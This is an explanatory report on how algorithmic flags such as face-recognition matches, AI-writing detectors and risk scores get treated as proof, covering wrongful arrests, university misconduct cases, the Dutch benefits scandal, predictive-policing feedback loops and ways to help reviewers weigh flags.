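Jacksonville Beach already had a rule that face-recognition results were "strictly investigative leads". Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the Dillon search, told local news he would throw out an officer who sought an arrest based only on a match. But the ACLU says the police department's written policy didn't explain what further evidence officers needed. An officer can satisfy such a rule by adding a lineup, even if the lineup adds little to the evidence from the match.

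The warning may also be missing when the case reaches the next person. In Florence, Kentucky, a detective investigating a fraudulent cheque ran the suspect's face through software, which returned a mug shot of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Department policy required further investigation before a match could justify an arrest. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective wrote in his sworn complaint that he had found the mug shot with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. That wording didn't disclose that AI had chosen the face. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

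In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, ruling that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet tested the evidence.

Woodruff lost her lawsuit against Oliver. Judge Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled that Woodruff hadn't shown that Oliver lacked probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest. Levy also found no legal support for the argument that an officer who knows of no evidence of innocence must look for some. She did not decide whether the face match had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyers chose not to argue it. The two lawsuits were at different stages and involved different claims, but together they suggest that a lineup may protect a detective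 in court even when it does little to show that the suspect is guilty.

A rule against relying on a facial recognition match alone can work if officers apply it. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts after a facial recognition match, and she spent more than five months in jail. Her lawsuit says police in neighbouring West Fargo had looked at the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it (Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026.

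### How many wrongful arrests are known?

By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face-recognition match. In more than half, a witness had wrongly picked the suspect from a photo lineup. Attack of the Fanboy reports that by September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policing research group, put the number at 16 or more.

The real number is probably higher, because the ACLU's list omits both Osorio and Killinger, and an arrested person may never learn that police used the software. But the count doesn't show how often face recognition leads police to the wrong person, because nobody has a matching count of correct arrests. Detroit's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), which ended an earlier wrongful-arrest case, required a more useful check, an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a face-recognition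 lead. The city had to record whether police had used a lineup and whether they had any independent basis for the arrest.

### The same steps in a student's file

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it zero and met Newby three days later. According to the professor's report, Newby said that AI hadn't written the essay but that he had used Grammarly.

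Grammarly corrects spelling and grammar but can also generate text, so the remark is consistent with either innocence or guilt. The professor's report accused Newby of using Grammarly's generative AI. The university's integrity officer then wrote to Newby that the professor had found him responsible. This surprised the professor, who told Newby he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. Each had apparently relied on the other to decide, so the accusation and the seemingly separate finding rested on the same score and remark.

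Newby appealed, and the officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026). The judge held that the professor's message undermined the accusation and that the university had broken its own rules. It hadn't let Newby bring an adviser, had ignored results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written, and had let one official decide both the case and the appeal.

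The court ruling in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi decided neither who wrote the essay nor how accurate Turnitin is, so CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstates it by reporting that the court found Newby had not used AI. The other detectors' results were also weak evidence, since Newby's parents had chosen which ones to run. A better check would have been to ask the tutor how Newby wrote the essay, but the ruling doesn't mention anyone at the university doing so. The penalty was only a plagiarism workshop, but Newby's mother told Newsday that a second offence could have meant expulsion and that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

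### Complaints to the ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) without going to court. The OIA has published summaries of several AI cases, and in some of them, universities treated ambiguous answers as confirmation.

In an oral exam about an assignment, one international student said they had used Google to find synonyms because English wasn't their first language. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase, according to HEPI. Looking up a synonym is very different from having AI rewrite a paragraph, but someone who already suspects AI use may mistake the first for the second. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint.

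Another student had an oral exam so long after handing in their work that they said they had trouble remembering it. The university decided that they didn't understand the work well enough to have written it. In OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the ombudsman classes the student's complaint as justified. Poor recall is more common among students who didn't write their work, but after a long delay it is also common among those who did, so it is weaker evidence of who wrote the work.

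Universities can also give too little weight to evidence in a student's favour. In one case described by the OIA, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay, which also contained references that appeared to be invented. The student said they had mixed up their sources, and provided the correct ones along with earlier versions of the essay. The university still upheld the accusation and failed them on the module. This was a harder case than Newby's, because invented references are a common sign of AI writing and don't depend on the detector's score. Like a revision history, drafts that show ideas and sources changing over time are evidence that the detector didn't use, though they don't prove authorship, since a student could produce them with AI.

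Sometimes an investigation confirms the suspicion. One student, called to an oral exam because of concerns about their dissertation, admitted to the examiners that they had used AI to help write it. The student had not declared this use, and the OIA found their complaint not justified. An admission like this is much stronger evidence than a remark about synonyms.

These summaries can't show how often universities get such cases wrong. The OIA says in its *Casework note* that it still receives few complaints about AI. Students who accept a finding, rightly or wrongly, don't complain to the OIA.

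### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A whole agency can treat leads as proof, and the results are worse if the law punishes small mistakes severely. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score how likely each application was to contain errors, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores.

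Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why the model had given an application a high score. They therefore couldn't check whether the reason was sensible or had an innocent explanation, and could only search the parent's paperwork for a problem. Childcare paperwork often contains small gaps, so an official who searched hard enough could find one even if the model had flagged the family for a bad reason.

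The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the benefits office had handled nationality data unlawfully in three ways. The model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its risk indicators. The office also used nationality when it looked for organised fraud, and it kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities for years after it should have deleted them. The model's indicator did not include these second nationalities.

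Existing suspicion did harm even when the model was not involved. In 2014, officials who suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped payments to about 300 families who used it, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. They asked parents for more and more documents, often without explaining what was missing.

Officials and courts then applied the law in a way that turned small gaps in proof into large debts. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid the last €200 of their own contribution could have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019. The tax authority also refused affordable repayment plans to parents it accused, sometimes on little evidence, of intent or gross negligence.

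The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell into severe debt. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The scandal may explain why Dutch civil servants showed no selective adherence in a later experiment.

Officials selected many of the families themselves, so the number of victims does not measure how many people the model harmed. Removing nationality from the model would have made its selection fairer, but it would not have helped the families whose childminding agency came under suspicion. Under a milder law, a parent the model wrongly selected might have lost some time finding documents, or had to repay €200. The model helped decide which parents were investigated, but the effects of an investigation on them depended largely on the law and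 the officials' suspicion.

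## How do flagged cases shape later flags and outcomes?

Agencies often use the results of past investigations to build new scores and to check how well the old ones worked. A flag that leads to an investigation can therefore create a feedback loop, in which the flag changes the outcomes or records that people use to make or judge later flags.

A flag can start a feedback loop by changing where people look, which verdicts reviewers record, or how people treat the person it names. The evidence is best for loops that change where people look, including a mathematical proof, several simulations and some data from real patrols. For the other two kinds, the evidence is mostly arithmetic and a few studies that each cover part of the process.

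### Two areas and one patrol

The proof concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagined one officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn represents the crime records, with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

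Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls for area A and 40 black balls for area B, although crime is equally common in both areas and the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits. Over the next 100 days, the officer finds six crimes in about 60 visits to A and four in about 40 visits to B. The totals are now 66 for A and 44 for B, still a 60/40 split. The expected split stays at 60/40 however long the process runs, so the data never correct the initial imbalance, even though the officer records every crime accurately.

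In any single run, the split drifts by chance before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final split is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, A ends up with between about 50% and 69% of the visits in 95% of runs. If it starts with 6 and 4, the range is about 30% to 86%. So when few cases have been recorded, a few early discoveries can have a lasting effect.

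If the crime rates in two areas differ even slightly, the model eventually sends all patrols to one of them. In an example from the paper, the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% to A and 52% to B, but in the long run the model sends the officer only to B.

The drift can take a very long time, though. If the record starts with 50 crimes in each area, the split would need roughly 7,000 more discoveries to reach even 40/60. That would take one officer making one visit a day more than 180 years, and a force making 100 visits a day about two. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more or if the software forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with drug-crime figures from two areas of Oakland, California. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the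 patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police no matter where officers are patrolling. If reported crimes and crimes found by patrols count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of 57%. That is a much smaller error, but it depends on residents everywhere reporting the same share of crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which victims in some districts reported less. The software predicted fewer hotspots in those districts, whatever their true crime rate.

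Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards more of the discoveries from places police visit more often. If police go to A on 90% of days and B on the rest, the software should keep only 10% of the crimes they discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, 100 visits would produce about nine discoveries in A and one in B, and the software would keep an average of 0.9 from each. The urn then converges on the true ratio of crime. The correction assumes that a visit to either area is equally likely to uncover a crime that has taken place. If officers search people more aggressively in A, each visit there produces more discoveries, and the correction leaves that bias in the data.

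Police could also choose some visits at random and compare how much crime they discover per visit in each area. If the record shows nine times as much crime in A but random visits find about the same amount in both areas, most of the difference came from where police had been looking. Random visits are less useful for measuring small differences, because reliably distinguishing a discovery rate of 10% from one of 11% would take about 15,000 visits to each area. The same reasoning applies to an exam office that reviews more recordings from courses where it has caught cheats before.

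### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation that did much to start the debate. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in the city with an estimate of where drug users lived. The estimate combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of poor, largely non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

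They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing company, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. The software reproduced a bias already in its data, which can happen without a feedback loop.

To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran a simulation that added 20% to the number of crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, then fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. It predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation can't show whether patrols do find more crime, only what would happen if they did.

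Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights data organisation HRDAG. One objection was that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports and included cases where police arrested nobody. Another was that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, that most drug use happens indoors, and that the simulated loop would occur even if the map of drug users was wrong.

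A third objection was that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. That is a good reason, but it also makes Oakland an unusually favourable case for finding a feedback loop, because police mostly learn about drug possession by looking for it, whereas burglary victims usually call them.

### Evidence from real patrols

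A trial in Los Angeles tested PredPol's method on burglary and car crime that the public had reported. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 small boxes to patrol. Each day's map was randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and officers didn't know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found that each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

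Inside the boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm chose the locations. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. But if extra patrols also lead police to record more crime, arrests per recorded crime can stay level even when there is a feedback loop. The comparison is more convincing for burglary, which victims report, than for offences that officers discover.

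The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't immediately change who was arrested. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have been just as biased. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial didn't examine where patrols concentrate after years of use. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of the researchers who wrote the original 2015 report on the trial had a financial stake in PredPol.

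*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) offers more direct evidence on feedback, from an American jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, police there added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes. The system kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes but stopped sending them to officers. This let Jabri compare places with similar predicted risk, only some of which had received the extra patrols.

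The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though this evidence is weaker. When a patrol deters a robbery, there is no crime to record, so the area looks safer and the software may send police elsewhere. Patrols also add to the record when they discover traffic offences, which would bring police back if the software counted them. This system didn't, so the extra traffic incidents couldn't raise an area's score directly.

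The patrols still widened the racial gap in arrests. The gap grew for serious violent crime because police arrested fewer white people, while for traffic incidents they seem to have arrested more Black people. A school or police force could therefore prevent a feedback loop and still have unequal enforcement in the places its software selects.

Human planning can also create feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot-spot policing, an older, simpler method that sends officers where past crime was highest. Both developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, which is the reverse of the Oakland result.

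Data from actual use show unequal targeting but don't establish its cause. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports that, across more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions, the neighbourhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it didn't. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a steady bias in crime reports or real differences in crime.

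Software can direct attention to people as well as places. In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a list of people they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, and commanders were meant to contact them to prevent it. Lum and Isaac describe one of the roughly 400 people on the list, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record who received a warning visit from a commander. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. It suggests that some officers may have used the list as leads for solving shootings. If so, the list would have helped cause some of the arrests that seemed to confirm its predictions.

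### When verdicts become the record

In the earlier example of 10,000 exam sessions, software correctly flagged 180 of the 200 sessions with cheating and wrongly flagged 98 honest ones. Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and 50% of the wrong ones, about the share of fake alerts that Duolingo's proctors first upheld. They then record 162 real cheats and 49 honest people as confirmed cases, a total of 211. If the university treats these verdicts as the truth, it gets a misleading picture of the software:

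| | Reality | University's record |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with cheating | 200 | 211 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 211 |
| Wrong flags | 98 | 67 |
| Cheats the software missed | 20 | 0 |
| Precision | 65% | 76% |

The total of 211 is close to the true 200 only because the errors nearly cancel. The record includes 49 honest people and leaves out 38 cheats: the software missed 20, and the reviewers cleared 18. A university that compared the total with a reliable survey of cheating would see little wrong.

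The software appears more accurate the more reviewers defer to it. If they upheld every flag, its apparent precision would be 100%. If they rejected 71% of the wrong flags, as Duolingo's proctors did with fake alerts under revised guidelines, apparent precision would fall to about 68%. A manager who saw that drop could conclude that the software had got worse, when in fact the reviewers had got better at catching its mistakes.

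The 20 missed cheats don't show up as cheats in the record because staff rarely check unflagged sessions. If the software had missed 100, the record would still show none. The missed cheats count as honest in these records, so a new model trained on them might keep missing whatever method those cheats used. Ensign and colleagues point out the same gap in hiring software, which gets feedback only on the people a company hired, and in tools that predict reoffending, which get it only on people who were released.

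Reviewers who treat groups differently can also pass their bias on to the software. Suppose two groups each sit 10,000 exams, cheat equally often, and receive the same 180 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. Reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags in both groups. They uphold 32% of the wrong flags against group A and 82% of those against group B, the rates for Western and Chinese test takers in Duolingo's first study. The record then contains about 193 cases of cheating in group A and 242 in group B, so group B seems 25% more likely to cheat.

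A model trained on this record would learn to rate group B as riskier if its inputs included nationality or something linked to it, such as the test taker's location. Suppose the new model catches the same number of cheats but wrongly flags 1.25% of honest sessions in group B and 0.75% in group A. If reviewers judge flagged sessions as they did before, they will record about 262 cheats in group B and 186 in group A. The apparent difference would grow from 25% to 41%, although the two groups still behave identically. Duolingo's experiment measured only the reviewers' verdicts, so the retraining is hypothetical.

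A university can measure these errors by checking a random sample of unflagged sessions, but the sample would need to be large. The example has 9,722 unflagged sessions, so a sample of 500 would contain only about one of the 20 missed cheats. Sampling more heavily from sessions just below the threshold would find more of them, as long as the university corrected for the uneven sampling when estimating the total. The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions were flagged, or their usual bias will affect the check too.

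Planted cases, where the right answer is known, can show how far to trust reviewers' verdicts on flagged sessions. Suppose they show that reviewers uphold 90% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones. If all 278 flags were wrong, reviewers would be expected to uphold 139. Each correct flag raises that number by 0.4, the difference between the two rates. Reviewers upheld 211, which is 72 more than 139, so about 180 flags were correct (72 / 0.4). The other 98 were wrong, and reviewers would have upheld about 49 of them. The university could then report the true precision of 65%, but it still wouldn't know which 49 people it had wrongly accused.

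### Dutch checks on student grants

A Dutch fraud check shows how investigators' judgement can become part of a score. DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, pays more to students who live away from their parents. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that between 2012 and 2023 officials visited almost 27,000 students to check where they lived, and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. An algorithm helped choose whom to check, and its training drew on the "experience" of DUO's investigators.

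That experience was a poor guide. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, people already knew in 2010 that DUO's staff mainly chose vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that the algorithm gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Ethnicity was not one of the criteria, but the education minister concluded that the algorithm had led to indirect discrimination.

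A later study linked DUO's files to official statistics on students' backgrounds, and NL Times reports that students with a non-European background were heavily over-represented at every step of the checks. Privacy law often prevents auditors from getting such background data. Padh, Parie and colleagues (2025) used the DUO algorithm to study a way of looking for bias without that data, in which software groups similar cases together.

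Accusations against 37% of the students visited don't establish that the selection worked, because they came from the same investigators whose experience had shaped the score. Cursor also reports that students won one in four cases. DUO went years without evaluating its risk profile, so the bias that had entered the score remained there. To show that the bias grew with each round, researchers would have to compare the algorithm's selections over time.

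The minister stopped the use of risk profiles and ordered random checks, in which every student is equally likely to get a visit. This removes the selection bias and lets DUO estimate how often the students its old profile would have ignored break the rules. Random checks don't remove bias in how inspectors judge what they find.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A school that flags pupils as likely to drop out hopes to keep them enrolled. Suppose 100 pupils each have a 40% chance of dropping out, and the school responds to the flags with tutoring that halves the risk. Only 20 drop out, so the software seems to have overestimated the risk. If the school retrains the software on these results without recording who had tutoring, it will estimate the risk for similar pupils at 20%. It may then stop flagging them, and without tutoring, 40 of the next 100 will drop out.

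The opposite could also happen if teachers gave up on flagged pupils. If 50 of the 100 then dropped out, the flags would seem justified, and retraining would raise the software's estimates for similar pupils. Unlike cheating, dropping out is usually visible whether or not software predicted it, so a school can count the pupils its software missed. But it can't see how a flagged pupil would have done without the flag.

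The largest study of such a system comes from Wisconsin, whose education department introduced a dropout warning system in 2012. The system labels pupils as low, moderate or high risk using more than 40 facts about them and their schools. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils whom the system had scored in eighth grade, at around age 13. The labels were informative, but most pupils in every group finished high school on time: nearly 97% of those at low risk, 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk.

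To estimate the effect of the label itself, Perdomo and colleagues compared almost identical pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect or done slight harm, but it is unlikely to have done much harm, at least to pupils near the cut-off. Because the estimate is an average, the label could still have helped some pupils and discouraged others.

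Nobody systematically recorded what help the flagged pupils received, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The department advised schools to deal with high-risk pupils first, but let the schools decide what to do. If the label had no effect, that might be because the help didn't work or because pupils never got any.

The missing records also matter for later scores. Each year, Wisconsin trained new models on the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores were available for at least the last three of those years, so any effect of the warnings was already in the training data, after a delay of several years. The uncertain five-point estimate suggests that the effect was small compared with the 27-point gap in graduation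 between low- and high-risk pupils.

The scores may also have led schools to give help unequally. They underestimated most pupils' chances of graduating, especially those of white pupils. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, yet 80% of white pupils with scores of about 0.35 graduated, the same share as among non-white pupils with scores of about 0.6. A school that helped the highest-risk pupils first would have reached these white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to graduate.

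Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could target help just as well using only facts about schools and districts. Ten per cent of the state's dropouts came from five schools. Giving those schools more resources would avoid labelling individual pupils, although the same loop could occur if a school lost its extra resources as soon as its results improved.

Randomised trials of warning systems elsewhere have found modest benefits. In one, about half of 73 schools in the American Midwest adopted a system, and after a year they had slightly less chronic absence than the others. Perdomo and colleagues report that the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says that it also reduced course failures in the same trial. A year is too short to show an effect on graduation. Education experts interviewed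 for *Lost in Translation* (2022) pointed out that researchers who build such systems often pay little attention to what schools will do with the predictions.

### Do low expectations make a warning come true?

Some former Wisconsin pupils think being labelled does harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who had a difficult childhood and thinks her schools probably considered her high risk. She said of the system's labels, "you're not even giving them a chance", and credits her own success to people who cared about her and gave her a second chance. Her account explains how a label could discourage a pupil, but it can't show how often this happens.

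The classic experiment on teachers' expectations is Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They chose pupils at random at a Californian primary school and told teachers that a test had identified these pupils as about to make rapid progress. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils in the two youngest grades had gained more IQ points than their classmates. Older pupils showed no clear effect, and critics argued that the IQ test was unreliable for young children.

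Psychologists still disagree about how much teachers' expectations affect pupils. In a 2005 review, Jussim and Harber concluded that the effects exist but are usually small, and that expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate. They thought the effects might be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. The 1968 experiment raised teachers' expectations, whereas a dropout warning would lower them, and the two effects may differ in size.

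The Wisconsin estimate can't settle this, because it combines every effect of the label. A gain of five points could mean that extra help added five and expectations made no difference, or that help added eight and lower expectations took away three.

### Struggling students who get no warning

Colleges that buy a warning system from a company usually can't change the model, so they may try to make it fairer by adjusting its scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, Canada. The adjustments changed which groups had the most errors without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two of the adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

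Advisers have time for only so many students, and each adjustment may put a student who is coping well on an adviser's list or leave a struggling student off it. International students at the college had the highest predicted chances of success, so one who is struggling may have no flag and therefore receive no proactive contact. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the official measures look more equal while these errors persist or get worse.

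The researchers applied the adjustments to past records, so they didn't measure what happened to students afterwards or how later scores changed. But if an adjustment moves help from one group to another, it will also affect who drops out, which changes the data used to train the next model. Error rates that are equal this year may therefore not stay equal after retraining.

A college could find some of the students its warning system misses by having advisers contact a random sample of those without a flag. To learn whether the warnings help, it would have to choose at random who gets one, much as the Colorado child-protection trial hid the score for half of households. Detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 students in each group. Keeping a random group out of the warning system would also give the college outcomes that the warnings hadn't changed,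 which it could use to train the next model.

Such a trial could also test the effect of teachers' expectations. A school could randomly split high-risk pupils into two groups, offer both the same tutoring, and tell teachers the risk scores for only one group. If that group did worse, telling teachers the scores would have caused the harm.

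## What helps reviewers use flags well?

A school that buys a detector usually can't change the model, but it can change what teachers see, which cases they review and what rules they follow. A change helps if reviewers uphold fewer wrong flags without dismissing many more correct ones, and if it doesn't protect one group by harming another. Few studies measure all of this. For example, Duolingo's revised guidelines led proctors to reject more fake alerts. The proctors also rejected genuine alerts, but nobody knows how many of those were correct.

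### Deciding before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees a high score first may interpret the rest of the evidence to fit it. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings after a computer search returned his fingerprint as a possible match. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had mistakenly identified details in the print from Madrid because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. The FBI now makes examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

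A teacher could handle a flagged essay in the same order. She would read the essay and its revision history, write down how likely AI use seems, and only then open the detector's report. If she then writes down a second estimate, the school can check whether the same flag changes her estimate more for some students than for others.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, one of which was to ask for a decision first. Taken together, the three designs led the 199 participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation were shown straight away. But people most disliked the designs that helped most, so busy staff might skip them.

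Even if the school hides the percentage, the teacher still knows that she is reading the essay because software flagged it. The school would have to mix in unflagged essays to hide the flag itself, and if half the pile were unflagged, the reading time would double.

People may also stick to a judgment once they have written it down. Dutch primary teachers recommended a school track before they saw the test result, and they raised the recommendation for no more than a fifth of the pupils whose score just reached the cut-off for reconsidering it.

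### Hiding personal details

Reviewers can't react to a name, face or criminal record that they don't see. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, for example, past crimes swayed people who were comparing faces. A police force could give the person comparing faces only the photographs and have the detective consider the record separately.

Exam proctors who watch a recording can't avoid seeing the test taker's face, but a second reviewer could examine the typing data without seeing it. A teacher could judge an essay and its drafts with the student's name removed, though she may recognise the student's style.

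Some personal details help the accused. A teacher who doesn't know that a student is writing in a second language can't allow for a detector that misjudges such writers. The school could first show the teacher only the essay and drafts, then reveal the student's circumstances once the teacher has recorded a first judgement. No published trial appears to have tested this on misconduct cases, so its effect on false accusations and missed misconduct is unknown.

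### Planting alerts that are known to be false

Duolingo learned how often its proctors upheld false accusations only because it had planted false alerts for them to review. Planted alerts are especially useful for finding unequal treatment. Reviewers may uphold real alerts against one group more often because more of its members cheated, but if every planted alert is false, cheating can't explain such a difference.

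Planted alerts measure a whole team better than a single person. If a proctor rejects ten of 20 planted alerts, her true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. An organisation also has to make sure, as Duolingo did, that a planted alert can't affect the person on the recording.

Planted false alerts identify only reviewers who accept too many flags. To find reviewers who dismiss too many, an organisation also needs planted cases of real misconduct. Airports do something similar when their X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of passengers' bags.

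Reviewers might become more careful if they knew that some alerts were fake, but Duolingo didn't tell its proctors, so its experiment didn't test this. Knowing about the fakes could also make them too sceptical. In the earlier example of 278 flags, 180 of them correct, adding 28 fakes would lower the precision from 65% to 59%, so a reviewer should trust each flag only slightly less.

### Warning reviewers about errors

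The simplest remedy is to tell people that the software makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors and classified 60 images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each image and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. These errors were visible to anyone who looked carefully.

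In the first experiment, 175 students learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. These are the shares of the ten misleading images that people got wrong while the AI was on:

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
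| First ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | – |
| Second (general warning) | 17% | about 30% | – |
| Third (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, which used almost the same procedure with 243 people. The true effect is probably in between. Even with a warning, people in the third experiment got eight times as many of these images wrong as people who had no AI.

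The participants then classified more images without the AI. In the third experiment, those who had used it without a warning still got 24% of the misleading type wrong, compared with 15% of those who had used it with a warning and 6% of those who had never used it. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias.

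They also advise developers to state the error rate instead of the accuracy. Students who heard "80% correct" got 20% of the misleading images wrong, compared with 13% for students who heard "20% wrong", but that difference wasn't significant either. Not knowing the error rate doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The students who heard nothing estimated it at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet they followed bad advice most often.

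The warnings did little harm in these experiments, because people still accepted the AI's correct labels about as often. That may not be true for cheating flags. The participants could check each label against the picture, but a teacher can't tell from an essay who wrote it, so after a warning she might dismiss correct flags along with wrong ones. The experiments also involved no real or imagined groups of people, so we can't tell from them whether warnings help everyone equally.

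### Explaining the score

An explanation should help a reviewer see when the software is wrong, but it can also make the software look more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars cost more than $15,000. The researchers compared people's first judgements with their decisions after seeing an AI's answer. A random half of the participants also saw how much the car's features had influenced that answer. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

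Across the 12 cars, people switched from a correct judgement to a wrong AI answer about once on average, and corrected a mistake of their own 0.6 times. So the AI did more harm than good even when people formed an opinion first.

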